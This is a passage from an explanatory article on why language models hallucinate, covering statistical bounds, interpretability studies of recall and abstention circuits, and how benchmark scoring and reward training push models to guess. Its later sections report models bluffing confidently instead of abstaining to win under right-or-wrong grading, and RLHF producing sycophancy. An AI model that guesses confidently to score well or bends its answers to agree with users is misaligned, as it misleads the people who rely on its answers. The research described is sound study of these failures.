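Here $\min|\mathcal{E}|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The numerator is 2 because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know". The third term accounts for random variation in the sample.

Take a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong dates and a perfectly calibrated model with $\delta=0$. With 100 million training examples about birthdays,

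$$\text{err}\;\ge\;0.20-0.0055-0.0146\approx 0.18$$

With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90 and the bound falls to −0.71, which rules out nothing. For these values, the bound rises above zero only at about 330,000 examples. The bound is too loose to be useful for smaller training sets, but this doesn't mean that training on fewer examples makes a model safer.

Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorizes every answer it has seen. On an unseen question, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the training text does for that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 100 million examples and the other values as before, its error rate is at most about 0.201. The singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate that a calibrated model can achieve.

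The theorem uses the facts mentioned once in the training data to estimate how many others are missing from it. It does not imply that models get the once-mentioned facts wrong. The memorizing model answers all of those correctly and errs only on the missing facts.

OpenAI's short version, in which 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, also leaves unclear what the percentage is a share of. The singleton rate is the number of people mentioned exactly once divided by the number of training examples. Suppose 100 training examples mention 20 people once each and four celebrities 20 times each. The singleton rate is 20 per cent, although 20 of the 24 people, or 83 per cent, appear only once. The error rate similarly gives more weight to questions people ask more often, so the celebrities lower it.

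Adding honest abstentions to the training data does not eliminate false statements. If half of the examples about obscure people's birthdays say "I don't know", a calibrated model will abstain on about half of such questions and guess on the rest, because it has learned how often people abstain but not which of its own guesses are wrong.

The theorem also does not cover every fabricated fact. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucination about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, such as references to articles and books. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, so at least some of them must have another cause.

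### Other causes of error

The same reduction to classification also helps explain errors that don't involve missing facts. Some occur because the model can't represent the pattern. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model cannot complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" correctly, because both end in "out of". If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong half the time, however much text it was trained on.

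For questions with one correct answer among at least $C$ choices, OpenAI proves that

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\left(1-\frac1C\right)\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$$

where $\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of that design can reach. In the example, $C$ is 2 and the lowest rate is one half, which gives an error rate of at least one half. This version has no calibration term, and it works even for true/false questions, for which the ratio term makes the main bound useless.

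Letter counting shows a similar weakness in newer models. In May 2025, OpenAI asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials, it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. OpenAI infers that DeepSeek-V3 was poorly suited to the task, since both models had probably trained on similar data.

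Unfamiliar prompts also cause false statements. Few training texts include the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, and some models get it wrong. The theorem for questions assumes that training and use involve the same mix of prompts, and OpenAI expects higher error rates when they differ. Errors in the training text are another cause. OpenAI offers no theorem for these but notes that base models may repeat them and that post-training removes some, such as common misconceptions.

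Some questions have answers that no efficient program can find. If a prompt asks for the decryption of a message and the model lacks the key, it can't distinguish the real message from a random one. Let $|\mathcal{M}|$ be the number of possible messages and $\beta$ a measure of how much better than chance the model can tell them apart. The error rate is then at least

$$1-\beta-\frac{2}{|\mathcal{M}|-1}-\delta$$

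For a secure code with a million possible messages and a calibrated model, this is almost 1. Here, too, the model could avoid errors by answering "I don't know" more often than the training text does, which would increase $\delta$.

### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) argues from the limits of computation that language models cannot avoid hallucinating. It defines truth as a computable function that gives the right output for every possible input, and counts any departure from that function as a hallucination. If a program can list all the models under consideration, one can construct a truth function that differs from the first model's answer on question 1, from the second model's answer on question 2, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

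This argument is valid for models of any size, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests. The truth function is constructed only to make the listed models fail, so the result is little help in estimating how often a model will be wrong about real birthdays or court cases. The argument also counts "I don't know" as a failure whenever the truth function gives another answer.

Other research studies the trade-off between validity and breadth. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a learner that sees one valid text after another from an unknown language. The learner knows only that the language belongs to a given list, and it never sees an example marked invalid. They show that the learner can eventually produce only new, valid texts, but it may have to restrict itself to a small part of the language to do so.

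*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2025) examines what happens when the learner must also cover the whole language. According to OpenAI, the two papers together show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data will either produce invalid texts or fail to produce some valid ones. These results concern what a learner can achieve with unlimited examples. Unlike the singleton bound, they don't give an error rate for a model trained on a finite sample.

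OpenAI disputes the claim that hallucination is inevitable by giving a counterexample. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8, and output "I don't know" for everything else, so it would never hallucinate. OpenAI concludes that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and its theorem applies to them only if they are calibrated.

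The counterexample shows that not every possible system must hallucinate, but it is narrow, which illustrates the trade-off the other theorists describe. The disagreement is mostly about whether a model may abstain, and the theorems don't establish how many useful answers a real assistant would lose by abstaining.

### Testing the theory

Outsiders cannot easily check the singleton bound on a commercial model, because they can't count how often each fact occurs in undisclosed training data. Miao and Kearns, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), therefore trained small models on synthetic data in which they controlled the share of facts that occur once. Hallucination rose with that share, as the theory predicts. When they deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating selected training examples, hallucination fell, which also supports the role of the calibration term.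 However, small models trained on artificial facts may not behave like an assistant trained on a large part of the web.

Language models can make errors about facts they know. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (July 2026) propose that a strong association from pretraining can override a decisive detail in the prompt. For example, many models advise walking to a car wash 50 meters away because they associate short distances with walking, even though the car has to be there.

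The mathematical model assumes that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two competing associations. Under that assumption, the more frequent association prevails almost by definition, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

In the main experiment, a model read a description that fitted two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them, and had to choose between their names. There were 2,925 such questions, and the models could not search the web. Separate questions checked whether the model knew the two facts it needed. The table gives the results at each model's higher reasoning setting.

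| Model | Wrong choices (%) | Wrong choices when it knew both facts (%) | Share of all wrong choices made despite knowing both facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.6 | 6.0 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.1 | 2.6 | 80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 53 |

Gemini helped to write the questions, so its low error rate may be misleading. With less reasoning, Claude's rate was 23.9 per cent and DeepSeek's 37.2 per cent. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, none of the four models in the table made errors. Errors were much more common when a model had failed at least one of the separate questions, so missing knowledge still mattered. But it can't explain the many wrong choices that models made despite having both facts.

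These results do not contradict the singleton bound, which concerns answers that are absent from the training data. Many of the errors would count as reasoning slips. The questions also required models to choose between two names, so they did not test whether a model would abstain.

The study supports its explanation only indirectly. Hu and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they estimated each scientist's fame from Wikipedia page views, page length and links. Models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what a simple bias towards familiar names would produce. GPT-5.2's error rate at the higher setting was 8.2 per cent in those cases and 13.5 per cent in the others. Hu and colleagues suggest that the misleading associations are more specific, such as a link between a scientist and a particular award or institution, but they did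 not measure how often those links occur in the training data.

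## How the network recalls a fact and decides to answer

The theory of pretraining errors is only about the probabilities a model gives to texts. Researchers can also record the numbers the network computes while producing an answer, and change some of them to see whether the answer changes. These experiments suggest that recalling a fact and starting to answer are partly separate processes, so a model can begin an answer without having the fact.

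### The path of a question through a transformer

Today's language models are nearly all transformers, networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. The network turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write it as

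$$h_i^{(l)}=h_i^{(l-1)}+a_i^{(l)}+m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$. The other two terms are the contributions of the layer's two parts, attention ($a$) and a feed-forward layer ($m$).

An attention layer moves information between tokens. Each of its several attention heads assigns weights to the tokens so far and adds a weighted mix of their information to the current one. A feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

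GPT models complete the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". The network predicts this at the word "of", whose vector at first holds no information about the Space Needle. Some part of the network must therefore supply the city, and attention must bring information from the name to "of".

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that such a layer can work like a memory. Leaving out constant terms, its output for an input vector $x$ is

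$$\text{FF}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Each neuron has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The key detects a pattern in the input, and the neuron adds the value to the residual stream when that pattern occurs. The function $f$ typically sets negative numbers to zero. For example, if $x\cdot k_1=2$ and $x\cdot k_2=-1$, the layer adds $2v_1$ and nothing from the second neuron.

To find out what the keys detect, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each key most, and graduate students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the sentence beginnings often shared their last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. For up to 3.5 per cent of neurons in the upper layers, the value also favoured the word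 that followed the key's strongest example, compared with 0.0004 per cent by chance.

However, a fact doesn't have a neuron to itself. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the token that the whole layer ranked highest was not ranked highest by any single neuron in it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of these layers.

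### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues developed a method called causal tracing to find out which of these computations a factual answer depends on. It runs the network three times on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the network predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record every vector along the way.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the tokens in "The Space Needle". The network loses information about the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
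3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but reset one later vector to its value from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that vector held information the answer depends on.

The effect of restoring a vector is the difference between the last two runs in the probability of the correct answer $o$:

$$\text{IE}=P_{\text{restored}}(o)-P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

The researchers applied the method to 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, almost half. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the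 prompt.

In a further test, the researchers restored one vector at the subject's last token while holding the feed-forward outputs there in their corrupted state. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then no longer helped, because it could not change the outputs of the later feed-forward layers. Holding the attention outputs in their corrupted state had no comparable effect.

Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network take in the subject's name and add properties of the subject to the vector of the name's last token. Attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar structure in another model, GPT-J, where early attention also had an effect while the network processed the name.

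Causal tracing shows which intermediate results an answer depends on, but not which weights store the fact. Meng and colleagues tested their idea that feed-forward weights store facts by editing those weights to change specific facts. Tracing also starts from facts the model recalls correctly, so it doesn't explain what happens when the model has no fact to recall.

### Recognizing a familiar name

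Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, compared what happens inside a network when it processes names it can recall facts about and names it can't. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector in the residual stream as a combination of a few directions from a large collection. Many of these directions correspond to a recognizable concept. In the middle layers, the researchers found some directions that were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, for all four kinds of entity. One "unknown" direction was active on the made-up player Wilson Brown, the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men*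 and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

To test whether these directions affect answers, the researchers added them to the residual stream:

$$h^{\text{new}}=h+\alpha d$$

Here $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the intervention. Without intervention, the small post-trained Gemma 2 model declined to answer some of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline almost all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. The "known" direction had a weaker effect, but adding it could make the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, where it had otherwise declined.

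Adding the "unknown" direction also made later attention heads give less weight to the name, so they extracted less information about it. This suggests that the direction affects recall as well as the wording of the reply. Ferrando and colleagues had found the directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, so post-training seems to have used a distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names that already existed after pretraining. The interventions were very strong, though, at about twice the size of the residual stream, and they had less effect on two larger models.

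In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the model's feed-forward layers with a more interpretable network of 30 million "features", most of them inactive on any given prompt. A group of "can't answer" features appeared to be active by default when a user made a request. Features for familiar names and known answers suppressed this group.

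The model declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, but answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the "can't answer" features became less active and the model, still lacking the fact, named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

The same thing can happen without an intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known image recognition paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name weakly activated some of the features for known names and answers, although the model apparently could not recall a paper of his. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly suppressed those features, the model declined to answer.

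This may explain invented references, for which Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason in pretraining. An author's name can be familiar enough to switch off the model's tendency to decline, even if the model can't recall any of the author's titles. The same may happen when a model is asked why Home Depot's board chose its new chief executive, because the company's name is familiar.

These cases don't show how often this mechanism causes hallucinations. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are ones where it worked. Their interventions also had to be strong, and activating the features for unfamiliar names failed to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. Their account of the mechanism is therefore probably incomplete.

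### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

In the Karpathy example, the model treated a name as familiar when it should have declined. A model can also answer when its internal signals correctly indicate that it should abstain but are too weak to prevent an answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured this conflict just before a model produces its first output token. They collected the tokens that begin phrases such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence" into an abstention set $\mathcal{A}$ and put all other tokens into a commitment set $\mathcal{C}$. If $z_t(x)$ is the logit of token $t$ after prompt $x$, the margin is

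$$\Delta(x)=\max_{t\in\mathcal{C}}z_t(x)-\max_{t\in\mathcal{A}}z_t(x)$$

The model favours answering when the margin is positive and abstaining when it is negative. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, so its strongest answering token was about 26 times ($e^{3.25}$) as probable as its strongest abstaining token. On average, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6 per cent of cases.

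The researchers tested ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion weights, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. KUQ includes questions with no definitive answer. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions whose accompanying passage doesn't contain the answer. MuSiQue includes multi-step questions with one of the necessary documents missing.

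The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions well, but not perfectly. Nguyen and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC averaged 0.811 and ranged from 0.640 to 0.913. On average, the margin favoured answering for 27 per cent of unanswerable questions. The share was 11 per cent for Qwen 3.5 9B and 41 per cent for Gemma 3 4B.

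Because the residual stream is a sum, the researchers could split the margin into contributions from each attention head and feed-forward layer:

$$\Delta(x)=\kappa(x)+\sum_k v_k(x)\qquad v_k(x)=(u_{c^*}-u_{a^*})^{\top}c_k(x)$$

Here $c_k(x)$ is the output of component $k$. The vectors $u_{c^*}$ and $u_{a^*}$ convert the residual stream into the logits of the strongest answering and abstaining tokens, and $\kappa(x)$ collects the remaining terms. A component with a positive $v_k$ pushes the network towards answering. This decomposition treats the network's final rescaling of the residual stream as fixed.

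The researchers gave each component an adjustable gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on) to find the components that matter most. They trained only the gates, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the training twice, once with a pressure to close every gate and once with a pressure to open every gate. They classed a component as promoting commitment if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. These two groups form the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contained between 2.0 and 11.8 per cent of a model's components, with a median of 5.2 per cent.

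The commitment components were mostly in earlier layers than the abstention components. The total contribution towards answering built up over the first 80 per cent of the network's depth, even when the model eventually abstained. It then dropped sharply in correct abstentions. In false answers, it kept rising until about 90 per cent of the depth and dropped too late to change the outcome.

Making the abstention components up to three times as strong reduced the share of unanswerable questions the models answered from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent. (The starting rate in these experiments is slightly above the 27 per cent reported earlier in the paper.) But it also raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent. Making the commitment components ten times as strong almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but the models still gave some false answers even when the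 abstention components were a thousand times as strong.

Removing the commitment components flipped far more decisions from abstaining to answering (31.7 per cent) than from answering to abstaining (3.4 per cent), the opposite of what their name suggests. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also help to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. The gates classify a component by how much its contribution differs between the two kinds of question, not by whether it favours answering overall. "Early commitment, late correction" therefore simplifies what the circuit does.

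### What the trained policy gained

The researchers also trained a small separate network to choose between answering and abstaining, using the individual contributions of the circuit's components instead of only their sum. Averaged over the ten models and three datasets, it chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than a rule based on the sign of the margin.

| Decision rule | Right choices (%) | Answerable questions declined (%) | Unanswerable questions answered (%) |
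|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the model's own margin | 69.2 | 32.0 | 29.6 |
| Trained policy | 81.4 | 12.7 | ≈24.5 |

The last figure was calculated by assuming equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, which is consistent with the other figures in the table. It suggests that most of the gain came from fewer unnecessary abstentions, while false answers fell by only about five points. The models' own decisions were therefore poor both when they answered and when they abstained, so a general bias towards answering can't be the whole explanation.

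A policy trained on an equal number of components from outside the circuit was right about 69 per cent of the time, no better than the margin. The circuit's components therefore contain information that is lost when the network adds them up. On two new datasets, the policy trained on the circuit's components did better than the margin for all ten models and for two larger ones, with 27 and 35 billion weights. The average gain on these datasets was smaller, at 6.9 points.

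The study covers only questions that nobody can answer or that can't be answered from the documents provided. This is an important limit for explaining hallucination, because the study doesn't test whether a model notices that it has forgotten a particular fact, such as somebody's birthday. Some unanswerable questions may also be recognizable from their wording, for example because they ask about the distant future, so a network could detect them without any information about the limits of its own knowledge. The margin is also based only on the first token and common ways of declining, so it doesn't account for models that change course partway through a reply.

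### Neurons that predict hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons that predict false answers to ordinary factual questions. They had six models answer each of many trivia questions several times. They measured how much each feed-forward neuron contributed as the model produced its answer, then trained a classifier on these measurements to tell correct answers from false ones. A penalty in the training limited the classifier to a small fraction of the neurons.

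The classifier needed fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons to detect false answers. For Gemma 3 27B, it correctly judged 83.6 per cent of trivia answers, compared with 65.2 per cent for a classifier that used the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions, the figures were 72.0 and 61.8 per cent. The one exception among the six models was Llama 3.1 8B, whose chosen neurons did worse than random ones on questions about made-up things. Gao and colleagues found that the neurons also predicted false answers in the base models, and concluded that the neurons originate in pretraining.

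In a second experiment, the researchers multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor increased, the models generally accepted more false premises, followed more misleading documents, gave in more often to users who disputed a correct answer, and complied with more harmful requests. Gao and colleagues therefore regard hallucination as a form of "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. However, these tests did not measure how often the models got facts wrong.

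Two later studies disagree about how general the neurons are. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained such classifiers for five small models on six kinds of task. The AUROC averaged 0.783 when the training and test questions came from the same kind of task, but only 0.563 when they came from different ones. In one model, a classifier trained on computer code scored 0.210 on moral judgments, so its predictions there were wrong more often than right. Switching the neurons off changed the rate of wrong answers by only about 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

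This is weaker evidence about factual recall than it appears, because the study counted wrong answers on all six tasks as hallucinations, and those tasks included judging the mood of financial news, making moral judgments and finding security flaws in code. Neurons that fail to transfer between such different tasks may still transfer between different kinds of factual question.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found this using three sets of factual questions and two closely related models with about 4 billion weights. They tested transfer in one of the models, where a classifier trained on any one set also worked on the other two, with AUROCs between 0.626 and 0.868. Yet no neuron was selected for all three sets, probably because 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons that the classifier had left out. When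 many neurons carry almost the same signal, the penalty makes the classifier keep a few of them more or less arbitrarily. The signal is therefore more general than the particular neurons that Gao and colleagues' method selects.

The study gives little support to the idea that these neurons control hallucination. Switching them off lowered the share of correct trivia answers from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 48.2 per cent. If the neurons caused false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy or left it unchanged. But the scoring counted refusals as wrong, so the model may have declined more questions instead of giving more false answers.

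The H-neuron classifiers read the network while it is producing an answer, but Ferrando and colleagues found a signal that appears earlier. They compared a post-trained Gemma model's internal state just before correct and false answers about films, cities and songs, leaving out questions it declined to answer. One direction separated the two with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this direction responds to statements that something is unknown, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It ranks about one in four pairs of correct and false answers the wrong way round, so it is far from reliable, but it is much better than chance. At least some false answers therefore occur even though the network contains a usable signal of uncertainty.

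## How scoring and post-training reward guessing

A network can contain a signal of uncertainty and still answer, because developers test and train most models in ways that give no credit for declining. OpenAI compares the model to a student who bluffs on an exam instead of leaving a blank. The comparison explains much about hallucination, but not why one company's models guess so much more than another's.

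### Why a guess beats an abstention

Most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If $p$ is the probability that a model's best guess is correct, the expected scores are

$$E[\text{guess}]=p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0=p$$

$$E[\text{abstain}]=0$$

so an abstention never scores higher than a guess. OpenAI proves that the guess is in fact strictly better. If one of $k$ plausible answers must be correct, their probabilities add up to at least 1, so the likeliest has a probability of at least $1/k$. For an unknown birthday, this is 1/365. A model that guesses on 3,650 such questions can expect ten points and 3,640 false statements, while a model that admits ignorance gets no points at all.

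The argument also applies to models that can search the web, because guessing still raises their expected score when the search finds nothing useful. A few tests include questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell, and the argument doesn't apply to those.

The proof shows which strategy is best for a test-taker, but it doesn't show that any model follows that strategy. It can explain hallucination only if something pushes models towards high scores. Developers can do this directly, by using right-or-wrong grades as the reward in training, or indirectly, by keeping the methods and versions that score best.

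### How the main scoreboards treat "I don't know"

In 2025, OpenAI examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Eight of the ten came from two general leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from dozens of fields.

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. "I don't know" may therefore score lower than an answer with invented details. Language models also grade several of the other tests and sometimes accept wrong answers, which slightly increases the reward for bluffing.

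At least one prominent leaderboard has since begun to count hallucinations. VentureBeat reports that version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, gave AA-Omniscience's accuracy and hallucination rate a weight of 6.25 per cent each. Artificial Analysis now gives 10 per cent to accuracy and 5 per cent to 1 minus the hallucination rate. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, identifies these as the weights of version 5.0, which combines nine evaluations. Another of the nine, HLE-Diamond, also counts for 10 per cent and gives points only for correct answers.

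A small calculation shows what these weights reward. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 25 wrongly, and declines 25. Its hallucination rate is 25/50, so under version 5.0 it earns

$$10\times 0.50+5\times\left(1-\frac{25}{50}\right)=7.5$$

points towards the index. If it answers ten of the declined questions as well and gets six right, its score falls to 7.3. With eight right, it rises to 7.6. For this model, then, extra answers pay only when it is fairly sure of them.

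Version 4.0 was so much stricter that even ten more correct answers would have lowered this model's score, from 6.25 to 6.09. The hallucination rate counts only questions the model did not answer correctly, so the same 25 errors would have made up a larger share of them. The new weights remove this absurd result in this example, but they also make guessing more attractive.

### The price of two points of accuracy

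OpenAI illustrated the trade-off in 2025 with the SimpleQA results of two of its smaller reasoning models.

| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

The older o4-mini ranks first on accuracy. It leads by two percentage points but gives 49 more false answers per 100 questions, and deducting as little as 0.05 points for each error would reverse the order. The two models differ in more than their readiness to guess, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy o4-mini would have lost just by abstaining more often.

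### Confidence targets

OpenAI proposes that tests state a confidence target $t$ in their instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer is correct with probability $p$ can then expect

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. The table applies the formula to a model that is 80 per cent sure of its answer, and rightly so.

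| Confidence target | Cost of an error | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

OpenAI's paper prints a penalty of 2 for the target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would correspond to a target of two-thirds.

Some national exams penalize wrong answers or have done so in the past, including India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and earlier versions of the American SAT. AA-Omniscience, the test by Jackson and colleagues, subtracts one point per error in its net score, which amounts to a confidence target of 0.5. OpenAI wants every question's instructions to state the target. It also wants established tests such as SWE-bench to adopt the rule, because another specialized hallucination test would be easy to ignore.

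Stating the target also affects how models rank. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often wins under a light penalty and one that often abstains wins under a heavy penalty, so the ranking depends on a setting that the models couldn't take into account. If the target is stated, a single model can do best at every level by adjusting how often it answers. OpenAI calls this ability behavioral calibration. An evaluator can check it by comparing a model's correct and wrong answers at different targets, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

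In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues asked four leading models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under different instructions about abstaining. According to the notes to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, they graded the answers with SimpleQA's own grading prompt and tested the differences by bootstrapping, which repeats a calculation on many random resamples of the data. Because each model gets the same questions under each set of instructions, this design separates the effect of the instructions from differences in knowledge, which the comparison of o4-mini with its successor could not do. But finding out how a model acquired its readiness to guess requires experiments on training, because varying the prompt can't reveal it.

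### What reward training does to confidence

Post-training often includes reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers with high rewards more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rewards reflect what human raters prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem. A common RLVR reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the same rule that encourages guessing on tests.

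This reward pulls a model's probabilities away from calibration. Suppose that for a certain kind of question, answer A is correct 60 per cent of the time and answer B 40 per cent. Pretraining's cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. If the model instead chooses A with probability $q$ and earns a point for each correct answer, its expected reward is

$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$$

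which is highest at $q=1$. The model then gives A a probability of 1 and is wrong 40 per cent of the time. Yet it is also correct more often than before, because choosing A with probability 0.6 gives an accuracy of only 52 per cent. The same change improves accuracy and makes the probabilities useless as a warning. In practice, developers usually limit how far this training can move a model, so the effect is less extreme.

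The best-known case is GPT-4, whose calibration on multiple-choice questions got worse with reinforcement learning in 2023. It is hard to tell whether the leading commercial models of 2026 show the same effect. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

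Research on openly available models is more informative. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measures expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. A model that gives every answer 90 per cent confidence but gets 55 per cent right has an error of 0.35. On maths benchmarks, every model in the study had an error above 0.3 before RLVR, mostly from overconfidence, and RLVR made the overconfidence worse. GPT-4's good calibration after pretraining therefore can't be taken as typical of all models and tasks.

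*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists several other studies that found overconfidence after RLVR. This overconfidence may also be hard to correct. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports that recent methods that add calibration to the training objective still leave models overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of question and reduce their reasoning performance.

On maths problems, however, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* that reinforcement learning produced a more reliable confidence signal than two other forms of post-training for combining several complete solutions into one answer. A method that used this signal and accounted for where it occurred in the solution did 6.1 percentage points better than a simple majority vote.

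These results are compatible, because combining solutions only requires the model to be more confident in correct ones than in wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model that inflates all its confidence values equally still ranks its answers just as well. Its calibration does get worse, however. Reward training may therefore preserve much of the information about which answers are likely to be wrong, while making the model's confidence too high to use with a fixed threshold such as 75 per cent.

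RLHF may add to the problem if raters favour confident wording, because the training then rewards it. People are likely to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and to double-check a correct one that sounds hesitant, according to studies that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite. This evidence is indirect, since relying on an answer is different from rating it highly. RLHF can also increase sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its confidence to agree with the user.

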